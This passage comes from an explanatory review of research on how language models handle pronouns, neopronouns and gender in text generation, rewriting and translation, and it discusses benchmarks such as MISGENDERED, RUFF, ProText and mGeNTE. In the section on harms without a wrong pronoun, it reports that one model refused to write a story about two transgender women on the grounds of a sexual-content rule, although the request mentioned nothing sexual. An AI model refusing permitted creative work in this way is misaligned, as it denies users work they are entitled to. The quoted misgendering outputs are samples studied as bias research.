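| Typical of women | 91.4% | 34.7% | 27.3% |
| Typical of men | 44.2% | 92.1% | 28.3% |
| Unisex | 81.9% | 83.3% | 38.3% |

A trans woman who had kept a name typical of men would have been in the 44.2% group, even though the prompt explicitly gave her pronoun as "she".

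Names still affected the answers of some models from 2025. Tang and colleagues gave models sentences such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and asked whether the person was most likely male, female or non-binary. For neopronouns, the answer key was always "non-binary". DeepSeek-V3 gave that answer 99.5% of the time for people with neutral names but only 70.1% for people with male names. The key is questionable, because people who use neopronouns are not necessarily non-binary, and "cannot tell" was not an option. But the gap still shows that the name affected the answer, because the pronouns were the same in both groups.

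A request for good English may have a similar effect when nobody has stated a pronoun. In *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024), Watson, Lee and colleagues asked older models to choose pronouns for named people. When the prompt called for "correct" or "natural" language, the models gave "they" a low probability, much as they did when told to sound conservative. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct a letter about Casey could therefore get a "he" or "she" that was not in the draft.

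The last cause is copying. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for it inside ten open models. Suppose that a text calls a technician "they", then mentions a customer called "she", and then leaves a gap for the technician's pronoun. A model could reach three different answers:

- "They", if it has tied that pronoun to the technician.
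- "She", if it copies the most recent pronoun.
- "He", if it relies on a stereotype about technicians.

The researchers copied part of a model's internal activity while it processed one text, inserted it while the model processed another, and checked whether the answer changed. They found that all three processes operate at once. A simple formula combining them predicted the models' pronoun probabilities with scores between 0.915 and 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match.

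Copying the nearest pronoun and following the stereotype contributed most to the formula's match. When both were removed from the formula for Qwen2.5-7B, the match fell from 0.915 to 0.700. Removing the link between the technician and "they" made little difference in most models and improved the match in two. These models can therefore give the right answer without keeping track of the technician, when the nearest pronoun or the stereotype happens to be right.

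Copying can even keep a model from giving a correct answer it could otherwise produce. When the researchers switched off a single attention head (a component that carries information from earlier words to the current one) in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on 50 test items rose from 46% to 90%.

The words "technician" and "accountant" in RUFF have no lexical gender. In "My dad is a nurse. She works nights.", the gendered word "dad" would probably bias a model towards "he" more strongly than any job title could. Neither this study nor the three benchmarks measured this effect.

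### Stated pronouns and pronouns in use

MISGENDERED states a person's pronouns, while TANGO and RUFF only show a pronoun in use. The "she/her" in Ana's email signature is Ana's own statement, but a colleague whose email calls Ana "he" may be wrong. A model that learned only to repeat the pronouns in a text would pass RUFF but also repeat the colleague's mistake. None of the three benchmarks has an item in which a stated pronoun conflicts with one in use, though real correspondence must contain many such conflicts.

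A full statement that Aamari uses xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself also gives the reader every form, whereas somebody who sees only "Xe left early" has to know or guess that the possessive is "xyr". RUFF avoids this difficulty by always testing the form that the text has shown, which also makes copying easier. In MISGENDERED, older models did better on neopronouns when the statement was fuller, scoring 4.8% with two forms and 9.4% with all five.

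For older models, seeing a pronoun used in a sentence seems to have been more useful than reading a statement of the person's pronouns. LLaMA-7B was right on 16.5% of neopronoun items in MISGENDERED, far below the larger Llama 2 model's 96% for "xe" in RUFF. The comparison is rough, because the models are different and MISGENDERED has 11 options while RUFF has four.

Newer models can reason from a person's stated pronouns. In one of Gautam's items, the prompt gave Elijah's pronouns as ae/aer/aer, and the task was to fill the blank in "lend ___ some money". A model with the extra training wrote that it was not familiar with these pronouns, compared them with "him" and "them", and correctly concluded that "aer" was the object form. However, a model's written reasoning does not always show how it reached its answer.

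### A person with two sets of pronouns

Hossain and colleagues say that their benchmark leaves out people who use several sets of pronouns, such as "she/they". TANGO and RUFF also give each person a single set. This is a large omission for the group these tests most concern, since many of the young people in the Trevor Project's survey used more than one set.

A test item about DeShanna Neal, the state representative who uses "she/they", might show "she" and leave a gap for the next pronoun. A model that fills the gap with "they" refers to Neal correctly but loses the point. If it used each pronoun half the time, it would score 50%, the same as a model that used the wrong pronoun half the time for a woman who uses only "she". TANGO's scoring has the same effect and also ignores everything after the first pronoun, so a text about Neal that began with "she" and continued with "he" would pass,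 while one that began with "they" would fail.

Scores for single pronoun sets are still relevant to Neal, because a model that can't reliably use "they" for anyone won't manage "she/they" either. But a model that scores well on "she" and "they" separately may still fail to use both for one person, or to recognize that both refer to the same person when someone else uses them.

Models may also misread the way people write their pronouns. The slash separates two forms of one pronoun in "she/her" but two different pronouns in "she/they". A model that had learned to read such lists by position, as the one that worked out "aer" seems to have done, could take "they" as Neal's object form and write "I called they yesterday". MISGENDERED could not reveal this mistake because each of its statements lists forms of only one pronoun.

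Accepting either pronoun as correct would remove the unfair penalty, but it would not catch a model that always called Neal "she", which some people who list two sets of pronouns would object to. Others, like some of the Gender Census respondents, prefer different pronouns depending on the day or who they are with. For them, a test item would have to include the circumstances to establish which pronoun was right.

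## What do tests that count only pronouns miss?

MISGENDERED, TANGO and RUFF each score one pronoun per item, either the word in a gap or the first pronoun in a continuation. A program can easily check thousands of texts this way. But a biography can still pass if it opens with the right pronoun and ends with the wrong one, or if it calls a man "this lady" and uses no pronouns.

### Testing one model in two ways

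MISGENDERED and RUFF are probability-based tests, which count the pronoun that the model gives the highest probability in a gap as its answer. TANGO is generation-based, so the model writes its own text. Chatbots also write text, so a good score on a gap test matters to their users only if the model also chooses the right pronoun when it writes. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the two methods agree, using six open models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral families and the pronouns "he", "she", "they" and "xe".

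To compare the methods on the same material, the researchers converted each dataset into the other format. One MISGENDERED item gives Reise's pronouns as xe/xem/xyrs, describes Reise as very stoic, and has a gap before "rarely showed any emotion". The researchers made two writing tasks from it. In one, they cut the text off before the gap and let the model continue. In the other, they filled the gap with "Xe", kept the rest of the sentence and then let the model continue, to see whether it kept using the pronoun after one more correct example. They converted RUFF in the same way, using only its items about one person.

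TANGO needed the opposite treatment. Given an opening about Jaime, an actor who goes by "they", a small Llama model wrote that in 2017 "she played" the main character in a film. The researchers shortened such continuations so that each contained only one pronoun, made a version with each of the four pronouns, corrected the verbs to match, and checked which version the model found most probable. They had to discard continuations that contained no pronoun.

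The two methods gave conflicting results on 20.2% of items, and on 24.2% of the items with "xe". Subramonian and colleagues also calculated a correlation for each model and pronoun. It is 1 if the methods always agree on which items the model gets right, and about 0 if they agree no more often than chance. The table shows the lowest and highest values. For MISGENDERED and RUFF, these values come from the texts cut off before the gap.

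| Dataset | Original format | Correlation between methods |
|---|---|---|
| MISGENDERED | gap | −0.05 to 0.18 |
| RUFF | gap | −0.06 to 0.24 |
| TANGO | continuation | 0.40 to 0.76 |

Agreement on about 80% of items can be no better than chance. If each method independently marked 90% of items as right, they would still agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A gap test of this kind can therefore give a plausible average and still be almost useless for predicting which items the model will get wrong when it writes.

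TANGO's correlations are higher because its converted gaps are in sentences that the model itself wrote, so the two results are not independent. The models would be unlikely to write the sentences in MISGENDERED and RUFF.

The two methods can give conflicting results even if neither is wrong. Suppose a pronoun comes next, and the model gives "xe" a 60% probability and "he" 40%. A gap test will pick "xe" every time, unless the rest of the sentence changes which pronoun is more likely. A model that is writing usually draws its next word at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it will write "he" about 40% of the time. A gap test also takes account of the words after the gap, which don't yet exist when a model is writing.

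Chance also affects the written results, even on their own. The researchers had each model continue every opening five times, and the five results often differed. In MISGENDERED, they differed most for "xe". One correct pronoun from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that its next attempt will be correct.

### What two readers found in 2,400 texts

Two of the researchers read 2,400 continuations from the converted MISGENDERED and RUFF items to see what the automatic check of the first pronoun missed. They marked each as using the right pronoun throughout, misgendering the person anywhere, or using no pronoun for the person. They agreed on 96% of the 200 texts that both labelled. For many of the models, the automatic check agreed with the human labels less often than that.

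Some of the automatic check's errors were cases of misgendering that it missed. One item gave Torre's pronouns as he/him/his. Llama-70B correctly wrote "him", then rewrote the whole item with they/them/theirs and started a third version with she/her/hers. The check stopped at "him" and passed the text. However, the model was probably imitating the form of a test item, so this is weak evidence that it would misgender Torre in an ordinary letter.

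Other errors were false alarms. In a text about a dietitian who goes by "he", a model wrote that people are better at writing things down than at trying to remember "them". The check counted "them" as the dietitian's pronoun. It also marked texts as wrong when the first pronoun referred to someone else.

Models often avoided pronouns altogether. After an opening about Casy, who uses "they", one model kept repeating the name: Casy wants to drive, Casy likes to go camping, Casy likes to play golf, and so on through several sports. OLMo-13B did this often. Llama-70B did it particularly for people who use "xe", although it wrote the other pronouns correctly.

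The automatic check counts a text without pronouns as correct, which can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model writes 100 texts about people who use "xe", with the right pronoun in 60, a wrong one in 10 and none in 30. The automatic check would give it 90%. Excluding the texts without pronouns gives 86%, and counting only correct uses gives 60%. The fairness index by Shan and colleagues penalizes missing pronouns, so leaving out pronouns raises a model's score on one test and lowers it on the other.

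Repeating Casy's name instead of using a pronoun misgenders nobody, but it is a problem if a model writes naturally about people who use "she" and clumsily about people who use "xe". Detecting that difference requires comparing more than one text.

The readers also noticed some patterns that they did not count systematically. Models tended to give everybody in a story the same pronoun, so a doctor called "she" would have a patient called "she", and a programmer called "xe" would have a boss called "xe". If the opening mentions no boss, calling the boss "xe" is unsupported gendering or close to it, but a test that checks only the programmer's pronoun can't detect it. Models also used the wrong form of "xe", as in "Could you read today's paper to xe?" The readers marked such texts as correct because the model had chosen the right pronoun and made only a grammatical error.

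### "Elizabeth is a girl"

The readers separately recorded gendered words, such as "man", "sister" or "male", that had no basis in the opening. These were common after the MISGENDERED openings, which give a name and a set of pronouns, and rare after the RUFF openings, which give only a job and use one pronoun.

One opening included "Elizabeth's pronouns are he/him/his" and then mentioned that Elizabeth had published a book. OLMo-7B wrote that "Elizabeth is a girl" and that he/him/his "are probably a boy's", and it referred to "her book". The word "her" is an error because it isn't one of the pronouns the opening gives for Elizabeth.

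It is less clear that "girl" is an error, because a pronoun does not settle a person's gender and a woman can go by "he". A stronger objection might be that Elizabeth is old enough to have published a book. "Boy" would look better next to "he", but the opening doesn't establish that either, so both words are unsupported gendering. Whether "girl" is also misgendering depends on Elizabeth's gender identity, but Elizabeth is invented, and the item gives only a name, some pronouns and a book. If a real Elizabeth had called himself a girl in interviews, the word would be fine. Subramonian and colleagues say much the same, and they recorded these words without counting them as misgendering.

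A larger model, Mixtral-8x22B, seems to have responded to the unusual combination of name and pronoun by making up a reason for it. Its continuation has Elizabeth working in transgender advocacy and includes the phrases "She's transgender" and "now identifies as male". The text supports this no more than it supports "girl", though it may look more respectful apart from the wrong pronoun. In a letter about a real colleague, it would either be false or reveal something he may not have wanted to share.

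A pronoun test would pass a text that Mixtral-8x7B wrote about Bralyn, who uses "xe". The text used "xe" and "xyr" for Bralyn, but it also had Bralyn attend a school that taught there are only two genders. The opening had described Bralyn only as diligent.

Subramonian and colleagues recommend that researchers test a system in the way people will use it, look at all gendered words as well as pronouns, judge those words in context, and centre the design on the people most affected. The conflicts between the two methods strongly support the first recommendation. The others rest more on the examples, which came from open models that were apparently not trained as chatbots and sometimes produced only a list of numbers. Current chatbots surely write more coherently, but they may add just as many gendered words.

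### ProText and the rewriting of messages

People often ask chatbots to rewrite or summarize a message about somebody else. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark from Apple for this kind of task. It has 640 short texts, averaging 66 words, written by 100 native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States. Each text is about one main person, identified by name (200 texts), job (180), title (130) or family relationship (130). The texts refer to this person as "he", "she" or "they", or use no pronoun. In one, the writer remembers a favourite teacher, "Miss Wren", and calls her "they".

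That last sentence contains an error of the kind ProText tests for. The writer calls Miss Wren "they", and "her" came from the title.

A model rewrites each text. The rewrite is acceptable if it keeps a pronoun that fits the original, uses a neutral pronoun, or uses none. It is wrong if it adds a gendered pronoun that the original lacks, which Kotek and colleagues call gendering, or changes a gendered noun or pronoun to another gender, which they call misgendering.

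They ran the test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in April 2025, asking each model to rewrite the texts as journalism and to make them funnier. Both models are now well behind the best ones. When the original used "he" or "she", fewer than 5% of the rewrites got the person's gender wrong. When the original used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added "he" or "she". The choice followed stereotypes, so a nurse became "she" and a doctor "he". For people in jobs without a strong stereotype, the models tended to choose "he".

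The problem was most common with titles and family words. For example, GPT-4o turned a message about a "Mrs. Thompson" who goes by "they" into an article. It kept "They've" inside a quotation but wrote "she" everywhere else.

The high rate for family words is harder to interpret. If a text mentions somebody's husband without a pronoun and the model adds "he", ProText counts this as gendering. But its rules allow pronouns that fit the gender cues in the original, and "husband" looks like such a cue. "He" is still an inference, but a much safer one than "he" for a doctor. ProText's categories do not reflect this difference, because they label both "husband" and "plumber" as stereotypically masculine, although only "husband" has masculine lexical gender. Adding "she" for Mrs. Thompson is a clearer mistake, because the original used "they" for this person.

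The rules cover nouns, but the automatic grader doesn't. Kotek and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet identify the pronouns in each rewrite and told it to ignore words such as "wife" and "father". They also checked the results by hand, which was necessary, since the grader's F1 against human labels was only 0.71 overall and 0.54 for texts without pronouns. By reading the rewrites, they found further problems in about 2.2% of the data, which they left out of the main rates:

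- A "salesperson" became a "salesman".
- A roofer called "they" became "these guys".
- Eli Thompson, who had cooked dinner for "the husband", became a woman with "her husband".
- A writer whose girlfriend Emma had left became "he".

In the last two cases, the models apparently treated couples as consisting of a man and a woman. A grader that checks only the main person's pronouns would not reliably catch any of the four cases.

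### The missing "mom" who is "he"

ProText includes a firefighter called "she" and a Miss Wren called "they", but no "mom" called "he" and no "Mr" called "she". Kotek and colleagues left out such pairs for names, titles and family words because the writers found them confusing and often produced inconsistent texts. They acknowledge that these pairs occur in real life and suggest that other researchers could add them with a program.

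The writers' trouble is believable, since a person who has never met a dad called "she" may well slip back to "he" after a few sentences. But the decision removes the most direct test of whether a rewriting tool would damage a text like Susan Faludi's memoir. A model that adds "she" for a Mrs. Thompson called "they" might well add "she" for a "mom" called "he", and ProText can't show whether it does.

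A program could easily generate the texts for these pairs, for example by replacing "she" with "he" in a message about a mom, but grading the outputs would be harder. A model could make the message consistent by changing "mom" to "dad" and keeping "he". ProText's rules forbid this, but its grader would pass the output because it contains the expected pronoun.

The writers could have been people who didn't find the pairs confusing. Kotek and colleagues consulted eight LGBTQ+ people who often use neopronouns, and they confirmed that swapping the pronouns in the existing texts would work. Adult children of transgender parents could have written the messages about moms and dads, probably without much difficulty, since some already write such messages.

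### When "they" is always acceptable

ProText accepts a neutral pronoun in every rewrite, even if the original used "he" or "she". This is sensible when the text leaves a person's gender open. In a footnote, Kotek and colleagues acknowledge that using a neutral pronoun for someone who has explicitly asked for a gendered one can be misgendering, and that trans and non-binary people know it as a slight. They say the problem doesn't arise in ProText, since none of its texts states such a preference, and that anyone who adds such texts should change the rule.

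The rule still has a drawback. Of the 380 texts about names and jobs, 180 use "he" or "she" for the main person. A tool that changed all of these to "they" would make no errors under ProText's rules. If one of those people were a trans woman whose friends had carefully written "she" throughout, the tool would have removed the word that mattered to her.

The models did make some changes of this kind. One text asked for a florist's contact details with the words "his card", and Gemini changed the florist's pronoun to "they". It did the same for a hairdresser and a graphic designer, both called "he" in the original. Kotek and colleagues saw this only when the pronoun went against the stereotype for the job or the job had no strong stereotype. If that pattern holds more widely, a rewriting tool could replace "he" for male florists but keep it for male plumbers, and both results would count as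 correct under the rules.

### What the people affected want from software

Hossain, Dev and Singh, who built MISGENDERED, later surveyed 33 American adults who might be misgendered about what they wanted software to do (*MisgenderMender*, 2024). Of these, 27 were non-binary and seven were trans women, with some overlap. More than three quarters wanted software to detect misgendering automatically. About two thirds wanted it to correct misgendering in news articles, biographies and AI-written text, but only half wanted this on social media. Some wanted to see the original words and judge them for themselves. Others worried that correcting a hostile person's post would make its writer look like an ally.

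A few of the requests would be hard to check with any test that allows only one right pronoun per person. One was for neopronouns in LGBTQ+ settings and "they" elsewhere. Another was for software to correct misgendering in academic citations but not in job applications, presumably because the right pronoun could reveal to an employer that the applicant is trans. The researchers surveyed 33 people and reached most of them through LGBTQ+ groups and social media, so the results don't show how common such wishes are.

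Hossain and colleagues collected 3,790 posts, comments and AI-written texts about 30 trans and non-binary public figures. Annotators saw each person's name, gender identity, pronouns and deadname, and marked whether the text misgendered that person. They could therefore identify misgendering through a deadname or words like "Mr" and "girl", which a pronoun count misses.

But the researchers inferred which nouns were acceptable from the pronouns: feminine nouns for people who use "she", masculine for "he" and neutral for "they". The annotators' instructions applied the same rule, so an annotator who followed them would mark "my father" as misgendering in Susan Faludi's memoir, and "my mother" as misgendering for a mother who uses only "they". The instructions make an exception for words about a person's past, so Andrea Kelley's "She was my stepfather then" would pass. The noun rule is reasonable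 for strangers' comments about celebrities, but it would often be wrong about families.

A simple program that searched for deadnames and disallowed words caught 96% of the misgendering posts on X, but only 23% of the posts it flagged misgendered the person. GPT-4 caught 75%, and 54% of the posts it flagged were misgendering. Some of GPT-4's errors involved quotations and sentences about what the writer used to think. Newer models would probably do better on both. Perspective, a tool that scores comments for toxicity, found none of the misgendering in the AI-written texts, which were polite.

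### Harms without a wrong pronoun

Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, asked more broadly what a language model can write that harms trans and non-binary people. They surveyed more than 100 such people in the United States, held five workshops with 20 trans or non-binary experts, and sorted the harmful behaviours into five main categories. Over half of the behaviours are representational harms, such as stereotyping and erasure. The other categories are harms between people, poor service, harms to society, and loss of money or access to services.

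Many of the behaviours involve no wrong pronoun. While preparing the study, the researchers asked a model for five plots for a play about a transgender person called Alex, who uses "he". All five plots were about Alex's identity, but none were when the researchers left out the word "transgender". Another model refused to write a story about two transgender women because it was not supposed to write sexually suggestive content, although the request mentioned nothing sexual. A refusal contains no pronouns for the women, so the automatic check in the 2025 comparison would have passed it.

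Models also invented deadnames for fictional characters, as in "Sarah, formerly known as Steve". Real people face a related problem when a model can't connect information about them that appears under two names. One expert called these problems "two sides of the same coin". A model may leave out half of a person's career if it never mentions their old name, but it may out them if it mentions the name freely.

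Ungless and colleagues distinguish harms that are visible in a single response, such as a slur, from harms that appear only across many. A story about a trans character's transition may be good, but it is a problem if nearly every story about a trans character is about transition. Of 104 people asked about this, 59 thought transition should be the focus less than half the time, and only five thought it should be the focus more than half the time. Llama-70B's avoidance of "xe" and the loss of "he" for male florists are also cumulative harms. To find them, researchers have to compare how a model treats different groups over many texts.

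The experts also voted on which behaviours developers should address first, and the researchers drew four priorities from the results: contradicting harmful input, showing a wider range of trans and non-binary people, preventing misinformation (especially unsafe medical advice), and not helping to turn trans identities into a political weapon. None is specifically about pronouns, although one expert described deadnaming as a kind of misinformation. This suggests that pronoun tests, which are the easiest to score, cover a fairly small part of what the people concerned worry about, though it doesn't show that pronouns are unimportant to them.

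Much of the worry was about problems that might occur. Only 13 of 110 survey respondents reported a bad experience with a language model on these topics, and 31 were unsure. The classification is therefore useful for choosing what to test for, but it is a poor guide to how often these problems occur.

In *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that average scores can hide harms that members of the affected group would recognize. They had 16 queer attendees of an AI conference examine four kinds of system, including mental health chatbots. The participants identified many plausible harms in half an hour. However, the researchers acknowledge that they did not run a conventional audit of the same systems, so they can't say which of these harms it would have missed.

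The setting also affects how much a wrong pronoun matters. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) gives the example of software that fills in "he" or "she" on a lease for a tenant who uses "they". The tenant has to misgender themself to sign. A pronoun test would count this as one error, just like a wrong "she" in an email rewritten to be funnier.

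## What is a correct translation when the language forces a gender?

A writer in English can use "they" for Alex, who is non-binary, and write a whole page without marking Alex as a man or a woman. The page might begin, "Alex is a nurse. They are happy because they have just come home." A translator working into Italian may have to choose a gender in the first line.

| English | Italian, masculine | Italian, feminine |
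|---|---|---|
| a nurse | un infermiere | un'infermiera |
| happy | contento | contenta |
| have come home | è tornato a casa | è tornata a casa |
| they | usually left out | usually left out |

The noun, the adjective and the participle have no gender in English, but each needs a gendered ending in Italian under the agreement rules that *ConGA* sets out. Italian speakers also tend to drop subject pronouns, so the translation loses the only word that showed how to refer to Alex.

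Spanish requires a similar choice, between "cansado" and "cansada" for "tired". German requires fewer such choices, because "müde" (tired) stays the same in "Alex ist müde", but most German job titles have a masculine and a feminine form. Sometimes the translation gives less information about gender than the English. Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025) point out in *FairTranslate*, a set of English sentences with French translations, that French possessives agree with the thing possessed. "His patients", "her patients" and "their patients" therefore all become "ses patients".

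A translation can easily lose a mismatch between noun and pronoun, as in the earlier example, "My dad is a nurse. She works nights." The natural Italian for the second sentence, "Lavora di notte", has no pronoun. If the translator writes "un infermiere" to match "papà" (dad), nothing in the Italian shows that the dad is "she". "Un'infermiera" would preserve that information, but a checker that requires every word about a person to agree in gender would mark it as a mistake.

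### Siblings, cousins and children

Most respondents to the Gender Census wanted to be called "sibling", but Spanish and Italian have no equally ordinary gender-neutral word. Spanish speakers say "hermano" or "hermana", and Italian speakers say "fratello" or "sorella". German has a neutral plural, "Geschwister", but people normally call one person "Bruder" or "Schwester". English "cousin" becomes "primo" or "prima" in Spanish, "cugino" or "cugina" in Italian, and "Cousin" or "Cousine" in German.

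Whether a translator has to choose a gender depends on the word and the target language. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, note that "child" needs a gender in Italian ("bambino" or "bambina") but not in German ("das Kind"). For "sibling", a translator can sometimes avoid the choice by writing that two people have the same parents, but this is impractical to repeat every time a story mentions "my sibling".

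Family words can require more information than gender. In Hindi, a father's elder brother is "tau" and his younger brother is "chacha", so a translator who reads only "uncle" has to guess. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, asked five open models to write short messages in Hindi, Tamil and Korean to relatives whose exact relationship the prompt stated. The best model used an accepted word 72% of the time and the worst 24%, so even a user who specifies the relationship may not get the right word.

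### The masculine default

The simplest policy is to use the masculine whenever the English leaves gender open. It produces short, familiar sentences, and traditional French grammar treats the masculine as neutral. But an Italian would also write "Alex è contento" about a man, so a reader who doesn't know Alex will probably assume Alex is a man.

The *ConGA* guidelines, published in March 2026, describe how to measure how often translation systems do this. An annotator labels each English word for a person as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, and numbers the people to match them with the translation. In the Italian, the annotator labels only words whose form shows a gender. In a sentence about women who fear they are overreacting, "reattive" gets a feminine label, but "sensibili" gets none because it has the same form for everyone. Names count as ambiguous, except those of well-known people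 whose gender other sources confirm. A masculine form always counts as masculine, even if the writer meant it to cover everybody.

The researchers applied the method to Italian translations by two systems, TowerLLM and mBART. When a person's gender was ambiguous in English and the translation gave them one, the results were:

| System | Made masculine | Made feminine |
|---|---|---|
| TowerLLM | 215 | 35 |
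| mBART | 221 | 29 |

TowerLLM and mBART both chose the masculine at least 86% of the time. Both also misgendered more women than men. TowerLLM translated eight women as men and no men as women, and mBART translated 25 women as men and two men as women.

These counts are easier to interpret than the accuracy scores in the same paper, which seem to divide a count of people by a count of words. A single linguist apparently did the labelling, so there is no measure of agreement between annotators. The scheme has no label for someone the text identifies as non-binary, so "ambiguous" would have to cover both Alex and a stranger whose gender the text never mentions, although a translator might want to treat them differently.

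One of TowerLLM's errors resembles a deliberate mixture of gendered forms. In the English, a speaker tells someone, "you're still dry, you're just being nice", and the translation uses feminine "asciutta" for "dry" and masculine "bravo" for "nice". A person who uses both genders might welcome this mixture in a letter about them, but the English here gives no reason for it.

Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, measured which gender models default to when the source text uses "they". They took WinoMT, a translation test built from Winogender and WinoBias sentences, and changed every "he" and "she" to "they". Three related models translated the sentences into Italian. Among the job titles whose gender a program could detect, 85.3% were masculine for Llama 2, 85.6% for a version with more training on translation, and 75.2% for a version also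 trained to follow instructions.

The last version also responded more to "he" and "she". Given pairs of sentences that differed only in that pronoun, it got both sentences right 36.7% of the time, compared with 13.1% for Llama 2. Training can evidently reduce the default, though all three models are far behind those of late 2026.

The scoring gives no credit for avoiding gender. Manna and colleagues left out translations in which the program detected no gender, and the standard WinoMT score counts them as errors. A system that skilfully reworded every sentence about Alex to avoid gender would have no result in their evaluation, and if it did the same for "he" and "she", its WinoMT score would be zero. Manna and colleagues acknowledge that the field still has no widely adopted way to test for bias concerning non-binary people.

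### Rewording to avoid gender

A careful translator could avoid giving Alex a gender by writing "Alex fa parte del personale infermieristico. È felice perché ha appena fatto ritorno a casa." Here Alex belongs to "the nursing staff", "felice" has the same form in the masculine and feminine, and the participle in "ha fatto ritorno" doesn't agree with Alex. The Italian is correct, but it sounds more official than the English.

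A neutral rewording can still contain feminine or masculine endings. One professional translator turned "pensioners" into "le persone pensionate", which is grammatically feminine because "persona" is a feminine noun, whatever the gender of the people it describes. A program that counted feminine endings would wrongly classify all the pensioners as women.

That translation comes from mGeNTE, a benchmark by Savoldi and colleagues. It adds Spanish, German and Greek translations to GeNTE, a set of 1,500 English sentences with Italian translations, for 6,000 entries in all. The sentences come from European Parliament proceedings. Half leave people's gender open and should be translated neutrally, while the other half contain a cue such as "he" or "Mrs" and should be translated with that gender. A system therefore can't succeed by making everything neutral.

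Five open models had to label each sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it. They labelled well, with average F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.94. But after labelling a sentence neutral, they often gave it a gendered translation, in many cases more than half the time. Larger models generally did better, and prompts with more guidance also helped. Results were worst for Italian and Greek.

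The researchers traced which parts of the prompt influenced the output of Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the better models. The label "neutral" had about the same influence whether the translation was neutral or gendered, so writing the label did little to make the translation neutral. The model also seemed to label sentences as gendered if they contained words like "he" and as neutral otherwise. That shortcut works in mGeNTE because its neutral sentences contain no such cues by design. It would be less reliable for "Alex, a non-binary nurse", where the text states a gender but neither label fits.

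The benchmark also shows why one reference translation is not enough. For 200 sentences in each language, three translators each wrote a neutral version. The versions were identical in only 9.3% of cases in German, 11% in Spanish, 13.5% in Italian and 14.9% in Greek. A score based on matching one translator's words would penalize most of the others' work. Savoldi and colleagues instead had GPT-4o judge whether each translation was neutral, and it agreed with human labels 92% of the time.

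Most of the gendered words in the neutral half are plurals such as "citizens" and "colleagues". This makes the results better evidence about groups than about one named person described over several paragraphs, where avoiding every gendered adjective is harder. Rewording also hides a non-binary person's gender along with everyone else's. That suits a report about pensioners, but some non-binary people want language that makes them visible.

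### New neutral endings

Some writers use new forms for this purpose. Italian writers may end a word with a schwa, as in "contentə", and French writers may use the pronoun "iel" and spellings such as "infirmier.ière" for "nurse". Linguists call the new endings neomorphemes. Neo-GATE, a benchmark of 841 English sentences with Italian translations, tests whether systems can produce them.

*FairTranslate* does something similar for French. Its 2,418 sentence pairs concern people in 62 occupations, and each French sentence has a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive version. Jourdan and colleagues gave four open models the English with a plain request to translate it, then with added instructions. They counted how many of the 806 sentences with an inclusive reference got any inclusive form at all:

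| Model | Plain request | Told to be unbiased and given examples of the forms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5 | 49 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0 | 86 |

These models hardly ever produced an inclusive form without being asked, but the second column may understate what they could do. The instructions said to use the new forms "only if explicitly requested", and a sentence with "they" isn't obviously such a request. The instructions also suggested spellings with a raised dot, such as "un·e", while the published list of forms to count uses a full stop, "un.e". Unless the scoring program converted one spelling to the other, it missed some correct answers.

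Many of the sentences also gave the models no reason to prefer an inclusive form. For each occupation, five of the 13 English sentences contain no clue to gender, as in "An engineer works at an industrial site". These make up 310 of the 806 sentences. The same English sentence appears three times with three different reference translations, so a system that always translates it the same way must be wrong at least twice. Even if all of Llama 3.3's 86 inclusive answers were among the other 496 sentences, it would have used an inclusive form in only 17% of them.

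The models also often misread singular "they" as plural. In 246 English sentences with "they" for one person, Gemma mostly wrote the plural "ils", and nearly half of its answers were still plural with the extra instructions. The other models often did worse. A few of these sentences allow a plural reading, but mostly the models turned one person into several, and being able to produce "iel" does not prevent that error.

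French has no agreed set of inclusive forms, so Jourdan and colleagues provide a dictionary of alternatives. A translation with "ul" can then count as correct where the reference has "iel". This is fairer to translation systems, but "ul" is still wrong for someone who uses "iel". The English "they" doesn't show which French form is right, since a person may be content with "they" in English and dislike the new forms in French. Readers who have never seen these forms may also struggle with them. Where the English leaves gender open, "iel" may suggest that the person is non-binary.

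### Measuring a translator's uncertainty

Tests usually evaluate one translation per sentence. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* that this is wrong when the source is ambiguous, because no single choice of gender is guaranteed to be correct without more context. A good model should be confident when the text makes the gender clear and uncertain when it doesn't.

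They drew 128 translations of each sentence from a model and measured how much the translations varied. Their simplest measure sorts them by the gender of the job title and calculates the entropy. If *p* is the share of masculine translations and the rest are feminine, the entropy is

H = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

With natural logarithms, 128 masculine translations give an entropy of 0, and 64 of each gender give 0.69, the maximum for two genders.

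This measure misses gender marked on other words. In Russian, the masculine word for "doctor" is also normal for a woman and can take a feminine verb, so a translation may be correct even if its noun and verb differ in gender. The main measure therefore compares whole translations. A program scores how similar each pair is in meaning, from 0 to 1. For each translation, the researchers take the negative logarithm of its average similarity to the others, then average these values over all the translations. The final value can exceed 0.69 because it also reflects differences in wording unrelated to gender.

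The sentences came from WinoMT, in versions that differed only in "he", "she" or "they". In the table, a model that recognized the ambiguity should have a higher number for "they":

| Target language | OPUS-MT, "he" or "she" | OPUS-MT, "they" | M2M100, "he" or "she" | M2M100, "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.23 | 1.12 | 1.79 | 1.45 |
| French | 1.79 | 1.43 | 3.22 | 2.78 |
| Ukrainian | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.05 | 2.28 |
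| Russian | 1.56 | 1.68 | 1.83 | 2.29 |

Both models behaved correctly in Ukrainian and Russian but not in Spanish and French, although their translations into Spanish and French were better overall. Choosing the system with the best general translations would not have solved the problem.

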